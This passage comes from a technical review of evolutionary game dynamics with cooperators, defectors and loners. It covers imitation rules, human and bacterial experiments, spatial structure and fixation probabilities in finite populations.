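The models agree when $\beta$ is small, which may be why researchers often treat them as equivalent. For larger $\beta$, their outcomes can differ qualitatively. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, with 10 players, the newcomer's chance of taking over rises towards a limit in the reproduction model as $\beta$ grows, but falls to zero under imitation. In the worked case, linear fitness also cannot be used when $\beta$ exceeds 5, because a cooperator among defectors earns $-0.2$ and would have negative fitness.

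Even the matching pair gives the same results only for fixation probabilities with two strategies. With three strategies in a large population, exponential fitness gives rates of $x_i(e^{\beta\pi_i}/\bar{F} - 1)$, where $\bar{F}$ is the average fitness. At equal shares and $\beta = 10$, the rates are $-0.145$ for cooperators, $+0.381$ for defectors and $-0.237$ for loners. About 38% of the defectors' gain comes from cooperators, compared with a fifth under imitation, so the population moves in a different direction.

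### Comparing a single encounter

So far, players have compared average payoffs. A less demanding assumption is that two players compare only the payoff each received in its latest encounter with a random partner.

For proportional imitation, this changes only the speed. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof, described there as non-rigorous. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so chance results cancel out in a large population. The copying probability cannot exceed 1, so the payoff difference must be divided by its largest possible value, which is $T - S = 1.4$ in the worked case. Even the fastest proportional rule therefore moves the population no faster than weak Fermi imitation with $\beta = 2/1.4 \approx 1.4$.

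The argument fails for the Fermi rule, as Fontanari notes, because the average of a curved function is not the function of the average. The correct equations replace each $\tanh[\beta(\pi_i - \pi_j)/2]$ with its average over all the results that the two players could have had. At equal shares, this has a large effect when imitation is strong:

| | Average payoffs: $\dot{x}, \dot{y}, \dot{z}$ | Single encounters: $\dot{x}, \dot{y}, \dot{z}$ |
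|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | −0.004, 0.018, −0.015 | −0.003, 0.017, −0.013 |
| $\beta = 10$ | −0.029, 0.149, −0.120 | −0.019, 0.023, −0.004 |
| Infinite $\beta$ | 0, 0.222, −0.222 | −0.025, 0.025, 0 |

In a 2006 paper on invasion and fixation, Traulsen and colleagues suggested that random variation in payoffs might act roughly like a change in $\beta$, especially when payoffs vary little. This approximation works poorly here at $\beta = 10$. When players compare single encounters, more than four-fifths of the defectors' gain comes from cooperators. If they compare average payoffs instead, that share is at most a fifth at this point for any $\beta$.

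Defectors still always gain on cooperators. Both have the same chances of meeting a cooperator, a defector or a loner, and a defector gets more in the first two cases (1.2 against 1, and 0 against $-0.2$) and the same in the third. A defector is therefore at least as likely as a cooperator to have a payoff above any given level. So under any rule in which a larger payoff advantage makes copying more likely, defectors do better on average when compared with cooperators, and better than cooperators do when compared with loners. The ratio $y/x$ rises as before, and mixed populations still end up with only loners.

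At infinite $\beta$ the equations become simple enough to write out. A defector's latest payoff exceeds a cooperator's with probability $x + y^2 + yz$ and falls short of it with probability $xy + yz + xz$. The difference is $x^2 + y^2$, so the net flow from cooperators to defectors is $xy(x^2+y^2)$. Someone who takes part beats a loner after meeting a cooperator, loses after meeting a defector, and ties after meeting another loner. This gives

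$$\dot{z} = z(x+y)(y-x).$$

Loners gain exactly when defectors outnumber cooperators, for any $\sigma$ between $P$ and $R$. A loner payoff of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.9, because players notice only who earned more. With average payoffs, however, a loner payoff close to zero made the loners' takeover extremely slow.

The way players compare payoffs also affects how far participation can rise. The table gives the lowest share of loners along the path from each of two starting points.

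| Rule | From equal shares | From 8% C, 2% D, 90% L |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 25% | 33% |
| Infinite $\beta$, average payoffs | 20% | 13% |
| Infinite $\beta$, single encounters | 33% | 21% |

Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, found a similar loss of information in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where players can respond to their partner's last move. In their simulations of 100 players under the Fermi rule, with a benefit ten times the cost, players cooperated 98% of the time when they compared average payoffs and 51% when they compared only their last payoff. Cooperation came close to the higher level once players remembered two or three recent payoffs. Their game has no loners and cooperation in it can be stable, so these percentages don't apply here. But the result suggests that the single encounter is an extreme case,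 and remembering a few payoffs may bring a population much closer to the equations with average payoffs.

### What people do

Experiments can test whether people copy those who earn more, and how strongly they respond to the difference in earnings. Counting how often people do what their most successful neighbour did is an unreliable test. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, more than 70% of choices fitted this pattern, but with only two actions available, many would match by chance. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found about 75% in another experiment. Defection was nearly always the most successful action nearby, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods at random 10,000 times, they found that the real figure was only slightly higher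 than chance, though the difference was statistically significant.

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation more directly by hiding neighbours' earnings, which imitation depends on, from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with four fixed neighbours. 80 people saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while 64 saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both groups, but people who could see earnings responded more strongly to payoff differences when deciding whether to switch. This is good evidence that earnings matter, although they concede that seeing a richer neighbour may provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying.

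Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) give the best-known estimate of $\beta$ in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They recruited 400 students in groups of 16, and each student played 25 rounds with four neighbours at a time. Mutual cooperation paid €0.30 per game, mutual defection €0.10, defecting against a cooperator €0.40 and cooperating with a defector nothing. Fitting the Fermi function to the students' switches gave $\beta = 1.20 \pm 0.25$. Grujić and colleagues later reanalysed the data.

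The value of 1.20 applies to earnings in euros summed over four games, so for average earnings per game it becomes $4 \times 1.20 = 4.8$ per euro. Mutual cooperation pays €0.20 more than mutual defection, and the worked case uses that difference as its unit of payoff, so the equivalent value is $4.8 \times 0.20 \approx 0.96$. At this strength, a player copies someone who earns 0.2 units more about 55% of the time, and the replicator equation is a close approximation. Traulsen and colleagues warn that their $\beta$ is too high for weak-imitation results to hold in every case, which is reasonable for their game, where totals could differ by more than a euro.

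The conversion assumes that people respond to money in proportion to what is at stake, which the experiment didn't test. Skipping the conversion is even riskier, because a given $\beta$ describes the same behaviour in a model as in an experiment only if their payoffs are on a comparable scale. That condition applies to the $\beta = 1$ that *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* adopts as consistent with experiments on people.

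The fitted rule also differs from the one in the model. The researchers couldn't observe whom each student had in mind, so they used the best-earning neighbour with the other strategy instead of a random one. When that neighbour earned the same as the student, the curves fitted separately to the two groups give a switching probability of 0.53 for cooperators but only 0.31 for defectors. The Fermi function gives 0.5 for both. If people in a well-mixed population switched at the fitted rates, cooperators would lose players to defectors even when both strategies earned the same.

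Many students switched when they had no different choice to copy. Among those whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Overall, 38% of early choices did not fit the rule of imitating the best neighbour. That share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites the 38% in support of models in which people learn from the results of their own actions. But the 38% is measured against a rule that allows no errors, and the Fermi rule would also produce some of these departures.

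Grujić and colleagues detected no difference in how people switched when their neighbours changed every round. This gives some support for applying the estimates to a well-mixed population, where partners also change constantly. But the estimates cover only switches between cooperation and defection, because none of these experiments let people decline to play. A model with loners has to assume that people copy loners as readily as they copy cooperators and defectors.

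## Why larger groups or fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation

In the pair game, defectors earn $r(x+y)$ more than cooperators in every mix of strategies, and this advantage drives the population to the all-loner state. The advantage depends on every game having exactly two players and on partners being chosen at random. If either assumption is relaxed, cooperators can sometimes earn more than defectors, and all three strategies may then persist. Calculations below without a named source follow directly from the payoffs.

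### The public goods game with loners

In the game that Hauert and colleagues published in *Science*, $G$ players at a time are invited at random from a large well-mixed population. Loners refuse and get $\sigma$. The $S$ players who accept form a group, in which each cooperator contributes 1 to a pool. The pool is multiplied by $M$ and shared equally among all $S$ participants. With $n_C$ cooperators in the group, a defector gets $Mn_C/S$ and a cooperator gets $Mn_C/S - 1$. If only one player accepts, no game takes place and that player gets $\sigma$. The parameters satisfy $1 < M < G$ and $0 < \sigma < M-1$, so a group of cooperators does better than loners and a group of defectors does worse.

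With $G = 2$, this is the pair game in other units. Two cooperators earn $M-1$ each, and defecting saves $1-M/2$ whatever the partner does, so

$$r = \frac{1-M/2}{M-1}.$$

The worked case corresponds to $M = 12/7 \approx 1.71$ and a loner payoff of about 0.21 contributions.

### When defectors lose their lead

Within any group, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators. But contributors get $M/S$ of their own contribution back, so a player who stops contributing gains only $1-M/S$. If the group is smaller than $M$, this is negative, and the player earns more by contributing. The table shows the case $G = 5$, $M = 3$, with the chance that a participant ends up in a group of each size.

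| Participants $S$ | Gain from defecting | Chance with 20% loners | Chance with 80% loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.410 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 4 | +0.25 | 0.410 | 0.026 |
| 5 | +0.40 | 0.410 | 0.002 |

Weighting the gains by the chances gives the defectors' average lead over cooperators. It is $+0.25$ when 20% of the population are loners and $-0.20$ when 80% are. Hauert and colleagues call this lead $F(z)$ and obtain

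$$F(z) = \pi_D-\pi_C = \sum_{S=2}^{G}\left(1-\frac{M}{S}\right)\binom{G-1}{S-1}(1-z)^{S-1}z^{G-S} = 1+(M-1)z^{G-1}-\frac{M}{G}\,\frac{1-z^G}{1-z}.$$

The lead depends on the share of loners but not on their payoff, nor on how many of the participants cooperate.

Whether $F$ can change sign depends on the smallest possible game, with two players. If $M \le 2$, no term in the sum is negative, so defectors never earn less than cooperators. If $M > 2$, the term for $S = 2$ is negative, and it outweighs the others when nearly everyone is a loner, because most games then have only two players. With no loners, $F(0) = 1-M/G$ is positive, so $F$ must cross zero somewhere in between. Hauert and colleagues show that it does so only once, at a share of loners $\hat z$.

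The full group faces a dilemma only if $M < G$, so $M > 2$ requires $G$ to be at least 3. But larger groups alone aren't enough. With groups of five and the worked case's $M$ of 1.71, defectors would still earn more than cooperators in every mix, and the population would still end up with only loners.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the defectors' advantage is $F(z) = (1-M/2)(1-z)$, so loners shrink it by cancelling games but can't reverse it. In larger groups, loners also make the remaining games smaller, and below a certain size those games are no longer social dilemmas. The incentive to defect then temporarily disappears, so cooperation returns.

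### How cooperators can lose in every group and still earn more

It may seem contradictory that defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group and yet less on average. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten and $M = 5$:

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
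| Group A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over both groups | | | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Defectors are ahead by 1 in both groups, but most cooperators are in the group with the large pool.

Although the example is arithmetically possible, groups of ten drawn at random would rarely differ this much, and with $M = 5$ defectors would be ahead by 0.5 on average. In small groups, however, random matching is enough to put cooperators ahead, because each cooperator makes up a large part of their own group. Suppose half of all participants cooperate and they meet in pairs with $M = 3$. A cooperator gets 2 when paired with another cooperator and 0.5 when paired with a defector, which averages 1.25. A defector gets 1.5 when paired with a cooperator and 0 when paired with another defector, which averages 0.75.

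### Closed cycles

As in the pair game, the population is easier to follow through the share of loners $z$ and the fraction $f$ of participants who cooperate. Under the replicator equation, Hauert and colleagues find

$$\dot f = -f(1-f)\,F(z), \qquad \dot z = z(1-z)(1-z^{G-1})\,[\sigma-(M-1)f].$$

Loners increase when the average net gain from a game, $(M-1)f$, is less than $\sigma$. The fraction of cooperators, $f$, rises when the frequency of loners, $z$, exceeds $\hat z$. In the pair game $f$ could only fall, but here it can recover, and $f$ and $z$ oscillate around a rest point at $f = \sigma/(M-1)$ and $z = \hat z$.

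With $G = 5$, $M = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the rest point has about 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners. Every other population that contains all three strategies moves around it on a closed loop. A population that starts with equal shares of the three strategies follows a fairly small loop, on which loners vary between 33% and 59% of the population and cooperators between 41% and 59% of the participants.

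The loops close because a quantity like the $H$ of the pair game stays constant along each path. Its logarithm is the sum of a function of $f$ and a function of $z$. Near the all-loner corner, the function of $z$ contains the term $(M/2-1)\ln(1-z)$. If $M > 2$, this term falls without limit as $z$ approaches 1, so a path can't reach the corner while keeping the sum constant. If $M < 2$, the term rises without limit, and the paths run into the corner.

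Cooperation survives in these cycles, but cooperators, defectors and loners all earn an average of $\sigma$ over a full cycle. This is because, under the replicator equation, $\ln x_i$ changes at rate $\pi_i-\bar\pi$. Each share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so each strategy's average payoff equals the population's, and the loners' payoff is always $\sigma$. In the example, everyone averages 1, the same as they would without the public goods game, while universal cooperation would pay 2.

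Making the public good more productive doesn't help cooperators either. Raising $M$ lowers $\sigma/(M-1)$, so a smaller fraction of participants cooperate. If $M$ rises from 3 to 4 in the example, the rest point still has about 27% cooperators, but the defectors' share rises from 27% to 53%. With $M = 3$, inviting ten players instead of five raises the loners' share at the rest point from 46% to 76%. Hauert and colleagues conclude that a higher loner payoff or smaller groups would do more for cooperation.

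The average shares over a loop differ from the shares at the rest point. Only the ratio of cooperators to defectors has the same average on every loop. Hauert and colleagues found numerically that wider loops have more loners on average, probably because the population moves very slowly near the all-loner corner.

### Whether the cycles survive other revision rules

Closed loops under the replicator equation may disappear under other rules, and Hauert and colleagues call their model "highly degenerate". They tried two other rules with $G = 5$, $M = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$.

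Hauert and colleagues simulated 5,000 players using the "imitate the better" rule and saw stable oscillations. In the 2004 paper on the dynamics of public goods, Hauert and colleagues add that the rest point can attract or repel nearby paths under this rule, depending on the parameters.

Under the best-reply rule, players occasionally switch to whichever strategy is best in the current population instead of copying another player. The oscillations then die down and the population settles at the rest point. But a population that starts near the all-defector corner first goes to the all-loner corner, and stays there until random shocks push it away.

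The payoffs explain why paths spiral inward or outward when players imitate. In the example, $\sigma$ equals half of $M-1$, so swapping the shares of cooperators and defectors turns $\pi_D-\sigma$ into $-(\pi_C-\sigma)$ and $\pi_C-\sigma$ into $-(\pi_D-\sigma)$. The mirror image of any path, run backwards, is therefore also a path, so a path that crosses the line $x = y$ twice must close. This argument requires only that the net flow between two strategies reverse sign when their payoff difference does, so it covers both the Fermi rule at every $\beta$ and "imitate the better", provided players compare average payoffs.

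At other loner payoffs the symmetry is gone. For the Fermi rule, the first term of the expansion of tanh keeps the sum described above constant. Inserting the cubic term and averaging over a small loop around the rest point changes the sum at a rate proportional to

$$(1-2\hat f)\,\left[(M-1)(1-\hat z^{\,G-1})+F'(\hat z)(1-\hat z)\right], \qquad \hat f = \frac{\sigma}{M-1}.$$

With $G = 5$ and $M = 3$, the square bracket is about 1.38. The sum is largest at the rest point, so small loops shrink towards it when $\sigma$ is below 1 and widen when $\sigma$ is above 1. Tracing a path through the six possible payoff rankings around the rest point gives the same condition for "imitate the better". The published example has $\sigma = 1$, which is the border between steady coexistence and growing swings.

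### Payoff assumptions behind the group result

Mathew and Boyd (2009), in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, object that results like these depend on special assumptions about payoffs. They mainly criticized the related claim that optional participation lets players who punish defectors spread from small numbers. They extended the payoffs to cover economies and diseconomies of scale, goods that are or aren't used up by participants, and cases where free riding pays more than opting out. Optional participation helped cooperation under some of these conditions but not in general.

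A simple calculation shows how much depends on dividing the pool. Suppose that each contribution gives every participant a fixed benefit $k$, with $k < 1$, however many participants there are. A flood warning works roughly like this, since one household's use of it leaves no less for the others. Contributors then get $k$ back in a group of any size, and the defectors' lead is

$$\pi_D-\pi_C = (1-k)(1-z^{G-1}).$$

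This is positive whenever anyone plays, so the population ends up with only loners, as in the pair game. Loners can restore cooperation in the standard group game because contributors in smaller groups get back a larger share of their own contribution. The objection seems right, and it limits the result to shared goods of that kind, such as meat from a hunt.

### Copying only within one's own group

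The model in *Science* also assumes that anyone may copy anyone else. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) splits the population into two groups. Members of both groups play together but copy only members of their own group. In the paper's main example, the groups contain 70% and 30% of the players, with $G = 7$, $M = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$.

Both groups face the same average payoffs, so $\ln(x/y)$ changes at the rate $\pi_C-\pi_D$ in each. If one group's ratio of cooperators to defectors starts at twice the other's, it stays at twice the other's. The same applies to the ratio of cooperators to loners. These two fixed relations between the groups determine the outcome. From some starting points, both groups spiral in to steady shares. From others, they swing ever closer to the edges of the triangle. From starting points on the border between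 these two sets, they cycle indefinitely. Groups that start dominated by a single strategy don't reach steady shares.

When the shares do settle, the population as a whole has the same proportions as at the original rest point, here about 19% cooperators, 37% defectors and 44% loners. Bousseyroux and colleagues therefore say that group-level imitation steadies cooperation without increasing it. It would not sustain cooperation in the pair game, because restricting whom people copy doesn't remove the defectors' payoff advantage if everyone still plays with everyone. In that game $\pi_D-\pi_C$ is always positive, so cooperators would lose ground to defectors in both groups.

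### Pairs with fixed neighbours

Restricting whom people play with has a much larger effect. Szabó and Hauert kept the pair game but gave each player four permanent neighbours, whom the player both played with and could imitate. They used the weak dilemma with $\sigma = 0.3$ and noise $K = 0.1$, and varied the temptation $b$. They placed the players either on a square lattice, usually of 400 by 400 sites, or on a random regular graph, where everyone also has four neighbours but the links are random.

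| Population | What happens as $b$ increases |
|---|---|
| Well mixed | Only loners remain, at every $b$ |
| Square lattice | Loners die out below 1.026; above it, all three strategies coexist at steady shares |
| Random regular graph | Loners die out below 1.039; steady coexistence up to 1.485; regular oscillations up to about 1.82; then growing oscillations until a strategy dies out |

Fixed neighbours help because cooperators and defectors no longer face the same mix of partners. Summing payoffs over four neighbours on the lattice, with $b = 1.5$, shows what happens where two strategies meet along a straight border:

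| Border | Payoffs on the two sides | Who advances |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | 3.0 and 1.5 | Cooperators |
| Defectors and loners | 0.3 and 1.2 | Loners |
| Loners and cooperators | 1.2 and 3.3 | Cooperators |

A cooperator on the border still has three cooperating neighbours, while a defector there can exploit only one. Defectors do better where they can reach several cooperators. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 6, while each of its neighbours earns 3. Defectors therefore invade at corners and along ragged borders, as Szabó and Hauert describe for the game without loners. But once they have converted the cooperators around them, they earn almost nothing, and loners can displace them. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, every new cooperator benefits all defectors.

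On the square lattice, these invasions happen everywhere but are not synchronized, so the overall shares stay nearly constant. On the random graph, they can synchronize and make the whole population oscillate. If the temptation is high enough, a population on the random graph can still end up all loners, even with fixed neighbours. At $b = 1.8$, with a million players, about 87% of runs ended with only loners and the other 13% with only defectors.

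With fixed neighbours, the average payoff in the population also exceeded what loners earn on both networks, although it was far below the payoff of full cooperation. The gain was smaller on the random graph, where cooperators have more difficulty forming clusters.

The thresholds apply only to the weak dilemma at these values of $\sigma$ and $K$, so they don't apply to the worked case, where a cooperator loses 0.2 to each defecting neighbour.

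In the *Science* paper, Hauert and colleagues combined fixed neighbours with larger groups by placing the public goods game on a lattice with groups of up to nine and $\sigma = 1$. Without loners, cooperators needed an $M$ of about 3.9 to survive. With loners, they survived at every $M$ above 2, and the loners died out once $M$ exceeded about 4.2. When $M$ was close to 2, however, the average player earned less than a loner, so the population would have been better off without the game.

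### An experiment with students

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested the group model with people. *Human Cooperative Behavior* (Semmann, 2003), a doctoral thesis, gives the full design. The subjects were 280 first-semester biology students, who played anonymously in 20 groups of 14 for 57 rounds. In each round a computer invited six of the 14. Each could take €1.25 as a loner or join the game and then decide whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The pool was worth 3.6 times the contributions, so in groups of two or three, contributors got back more from their own contribution than they had put in.

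During the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions in which one strategy was by far the most common. In round eight, students who had seen mostly defectors tended to choose the loner option, those who had seen mostly loners tended to cooperate, and those who had seen mostly cooperators tended to defect. These are the three steps of the predicted cycle. Over the next 50 rounds, when the screen showed real decisions, changes in the most common strategy followed the predicted order significantly more often than the reverse.

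| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among those who joined | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |

The model's shares in the table come from the rest point for $G = 6$, $M = 3.6$ and $\sigma = 1$. The students joined somewhat more often and cooperated slightly more often than the model predicts, but the figures are fairly close. Cooperation also didn't fade, with about 30% of choices cooperative in rounds 21 to 35 and 29% in rounds 36 to 50.

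The staged rounds are the strongest evidence, because the researchers could set the starting point and predict the next step. But the rounds don't show that students imitated one another. A student who saw many defectors and worked out that staying out pays more would behave the same way, and under that best-reply rule the swings die down in the model. The study also had no comparison group without the loner option, so the claim that this option kept cooperation going relies on earlier experiments in which contributions collapsed. Boun My and Chalvignac (2009) provide some support for the claim in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, where they report that an attractive exit option raised contributions and helped to sustain them.

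None of this tests the pair game. The students' groups could shrink to a size at which contributors got back at least what they put in, which can't happen in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The model for pairs predicts that cooperation disappears, so evidence of lasting cooperation in groups can't support it.

### A loner strain of bacteria

Bacteria can be used to test the game because they can't reason about the best reply. In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which needs iron to grow. Their cooperator strain releases pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron for any nearby cell with the right receptor. The defector strain uses this molecule but doesn't make it. The loner strain makes and uses a different, less efficient type of pyoverdine that the others can't use. The researchers found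 the loner strain by testing six natural strains for one that lost to the cooperator but beat the defector.

The bacteria grew in shaken liquid for 10 days, or about 50 generations, with a sample moved to fresh medium each day. In 11 of 12 cultures without loners, defectors displaced the cooperators, partly through new mutants that made less pyoverdine than the original cooperator strain. In all 12 cultures that also contained loners, the three strains survived and their shares shifted in the predicted cyclic order. When there was plenty of iron, so that no strain needed pyoverdine, the loner strain beat both others and the cyclic pattern of wins disappeared. The shared molecule, pyoverdine, therefore probably caused the cycle.

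Ten days is too short to show that coexistence would last. Inglis and colleagues kept the experiment brief because these bacteria adapt quickly to laboratory conditions, and mutants that exploited the loners' pyoverdine did appear. In a further five-day test, they included one such mutant as a fourth strain. The mutant became rare and died out in three of six cultures, while the other three strains continued to cycle.

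The payoffs again differ from those of the pair game, even when two cells interact. In the simplest version of the bacterial model, neighbouring cells that can use the molecule share it equally. With production cost $c$ and efficiency $e$ for the loner's own molecule, the payoffs are:

| Own type | Next to a cooperator | Next to a defector | Next to a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | $1-c$ | $1/2-c$ | $1-c$ |
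| Defector | $1/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Loner | $e-c$ | $e-c$ | $e-c$ |

A cooperator next to a loner keeps the whole benefit of its molecule, while a defector next to a loner gets nothing. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, they would both get $\sigma$. This difference in payoffs is enough to sustain all three types in pairs, provided that $c$ lies between $1/2$ and $e$. The product of the winning payoffs equals the product of the losses, since both are $(c-1/2)(e-c)(1-e)$, so by Zeeman's test for rock-paper-scissors games, the three types would circle forever under the replicator equation. But the measured cost was only about 0.2, and at that cost the types cycle in this simple version only if more than five cells share the molecule.

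## Working out the model in a finite population

In a finite population, strategies gain or lose players one at a time. If imitation is the only source of change, chance eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, and nothing changes until someone tries another. The long-run outcome then depends on how often a strategy that starts with a single player takes over. Calculations without a named source again come directly from the formulas, with $N = 100$ and $\beta = 10$ unless the text gives other values.

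### Where chance matters most

Players don't meet themselves, so each has $N-1$ possible partners. With $i$ cooperators and $N-i$ loners, the cooperators' lead is

$$\pi_C-\pi_L = \frac{(i-1)R+(N-i)\sigma}{N-1}-\sigma = \frac{(i-1)(R-\sigma)}{N-1}.$$

A single cooperator has no lead, so the next change is as likely to eliminate cooperation as to add a second cooperator. Two cooperators can play each other, but each meets the other with probability 1/99, so their lead is only 0.007.

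| Cooperators among 100 players, the rest loners | Chance that the next change adds a cooperator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 97% |

The first defector among cooperators has a probability of 89% on the same measure, and the first loner among defectors has 95%. Chance has the most influence near the all-loner corner, because the payoff differences almost vanish there while the noise term in the earlier equations does not depend on payoffs.

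### The fixation formula

Traulsen and Hauert derive the fixation probability $\rho$ of a single newcomer's strategy as follows. Let $\phi_i$ be the chance of a takeover when $i$ players hold the new strategy, so that $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$. The next event adds a holder with probability $T_i^+$, removes one with probability $T_i^-$, or changes nothing:

$$\phi_i = T_i^-\phi_{i-1}+(1-T_i^--T_i^+)\phi_i+T_i^+\phi_{i+1}.$$

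Rearranging gives

$$\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i = \gamma_i\,(\phi_i-\phi_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{T_i^-}{T_i^+}.$$

Each step up in $\phi$ is thus a known multiple of the one before. The first step is $\phi_1$ itself and all $N$ steps add up to 1, so $\phi_1(1+\gamma_1+\gamma_1\gamma_2+\dots) = 1$. Under the Fermi rule $\gamma_i = e^{-\beta u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the newcomers' lead when there are $i$ of them. The products become exponentials of sums, and

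$$\rho = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\Big)}.$$

The term for $k = 0$ is 1. When $\beta = 0$, all $N$ terms are 1 and $\rho = 1/N$, which is a good test of any version of the formula. As printed, the sum for the well-mixed case in Jeong and colleagues starts at 1 instead of 0, so it would give $1/(N-1)$. The sum in Song and Han counts the first term twice and would give $1/(N+1)$. Papers also differ on whether the newcomer or the resident comes first in the subscript. Here $\rho_{DC}$ is the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators.

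For defectors among cooperators, the lead is the same at every $i$:

$$u = \frac{rN+1}{N-1} \approx 0.212.$$

This is slightly more than $r = 0.2$ because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. With a constant lead the sum is a geometric series, and

$$\rho_{DC} = \frac{1-e^{-\beta u}}{1-e^{-\beta uN}} \approx 0.88.$$

Traulsen and colleagues give the corresponding result for any starting number of cooperators. Even 50 cooperators facing 50 defectors would win with a probability of only about $10^{-46}$. Their formula uses summed payoffs, so $\beta = 10$ becomes about 0.1.

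### One cooperator among loners

For cooperators among loners, $u_i = (R-\sigma)(i-1)/(N-1)$. Adding these leads from $i = 1$ to $k$ gives $(R-\sigma)k(k-1)/[2(N-1)]$, so

$$\rho_{CL} = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(R-\sigma)\,k(k-1)}{2(N-1)}\right)}.$$

The terms for $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ both equal 1 at every $\beta$, so the probability cannot exceed 1/2. The $k = 1$ term equals 1 because a lone cooperator is as likely to disappear as to be copied. In the worked case, the terms begin 1, 1, 0.93, 0.81, 0.65 and add up to 5.76, so $\rho_{CL} \approx 0.17$, which is 17 times the chance under random copying. Most of the risk comes while cooperators are few. Three cooperators succeed with probability 0.51, five with 0.76 and ten with 0.99.

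Replacing the sum by the area under a bell curve, as Traulsen and colleagues do for games in general, shows how the result depends on population size:

$$\rho_{CL} \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\dfrac{\pi(N-1)}{2\beta(R-\sigma)}}}.$$

This gives 0.175 in the worked case. The approximation works when the population is large enough for the terms to fall smoothly and $\beta$ is large enough for them to become negligible before $k$ reaches $N$. A hundredfold increase in $N$ then cuts the probability to roughly a tenth of its previous value.

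All this depends on a lone cooperator earning the same payoff as the loners. In the game with exiters, where cooperators earn less than exiters until there are about 30 cooperators, the same formula gives a takeover probability of about $10^{-21}$, so cooperation would practically never return.

### When new strategies are very rare

Suppose players occasionally switch to a random strategy, which many papers call mutation. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutation. The population then nearly always consists of a single type, so we only need to track how often it moves from one corner of the triangle to another. Each mutation introduces one of the two absent strategies, each with probability 1/2, and the fixation formula gives the probability that the new strategy takes over.

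| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomers' lead when there are $i$ | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | $(rN+1)/(N-1)$ | 0.88 |
| Loner | Defectors | $\sigma(N-1-i)/(N-1)$ | 0.95 |
| Cooperator | Loners | $(R-\sigma)(i-1)/(N-1)$ | 0.17 |
| Cooperator | Defectors | $-(rN+1)/(N-1)$ | about $10^{-91}$ |
| Defector | Loners | $-\sigma(i-1)/(N-1)$ | about $10^{-64}$ |
| Loner | Cooperators | $-(R-\sigma)(N-1-i)/(N-1)$ | about $10^{-150}$ |

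In general, as Jeong and colleagues show, the long-run shares are proportional to

$$x \propto \rho_{CD}\rho_{CL}+\rho_{CL}\rho_{LD}+\rho_{CD}\rho_{DL},$$

$$y \propto \rho_{DL}\rho_{DC}+\rho_{DC}\rho_{CL}+\rho_{DL}\rho_{LC},$$

$$z \propto \rho_{LC}\rho_{LD}+\rho_{LD}\rho_{DC}+\rho_{LC}\rho_{CD}.$$

The last three probabilities in the table are so small that the population only ever moves in one direction, from cooperators to defectors to loners and back. Each corner then gets a share of time inversely proportional to the chance of leaving it:

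$$x:y:z = \frac{1}{0.880}:\frac{1}{0.949}:\frac{1}{0.174} \approx 1.14:1.05:5.76.$$

The population spends about 14% of its time as all cooperators, 13% as all defectors and 72% as all loners. An all-loner period lasts an average of 11.5 random switches, because only half of the switches introduce a cooperator and only 17% of those cooperators take over the population. All-cooperator and all-defector periods each last little more than two switches on average.

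These are shares of time. At almost any moment everyone has the same strategy, so cooperators rarely live alongside loners. The average payoff over time is $0.14 \times 1 + 0.72 \times 0.3 \approx 0.36$, a little more than the 0.3 that permanent loners would earn.

Switches must be rarer in larger populations. Traulsen and Hauert require a rate far below $1/N^2$, which is one switch in 10,000 events for 100 players. That may be stricter than necessary. In simulations of a group game, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that the approximation still worked at rates around $1/N$. Jeong and colleagues simulated 50 players with a rate of 0.0002, half of $1/N^2$, and got shares close to the formulas but slightly nearer to one third each, as random switching would produce.

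### Stronger imitation and larger populations

The shares do not move steadily in one direction as $\beta$ increases.

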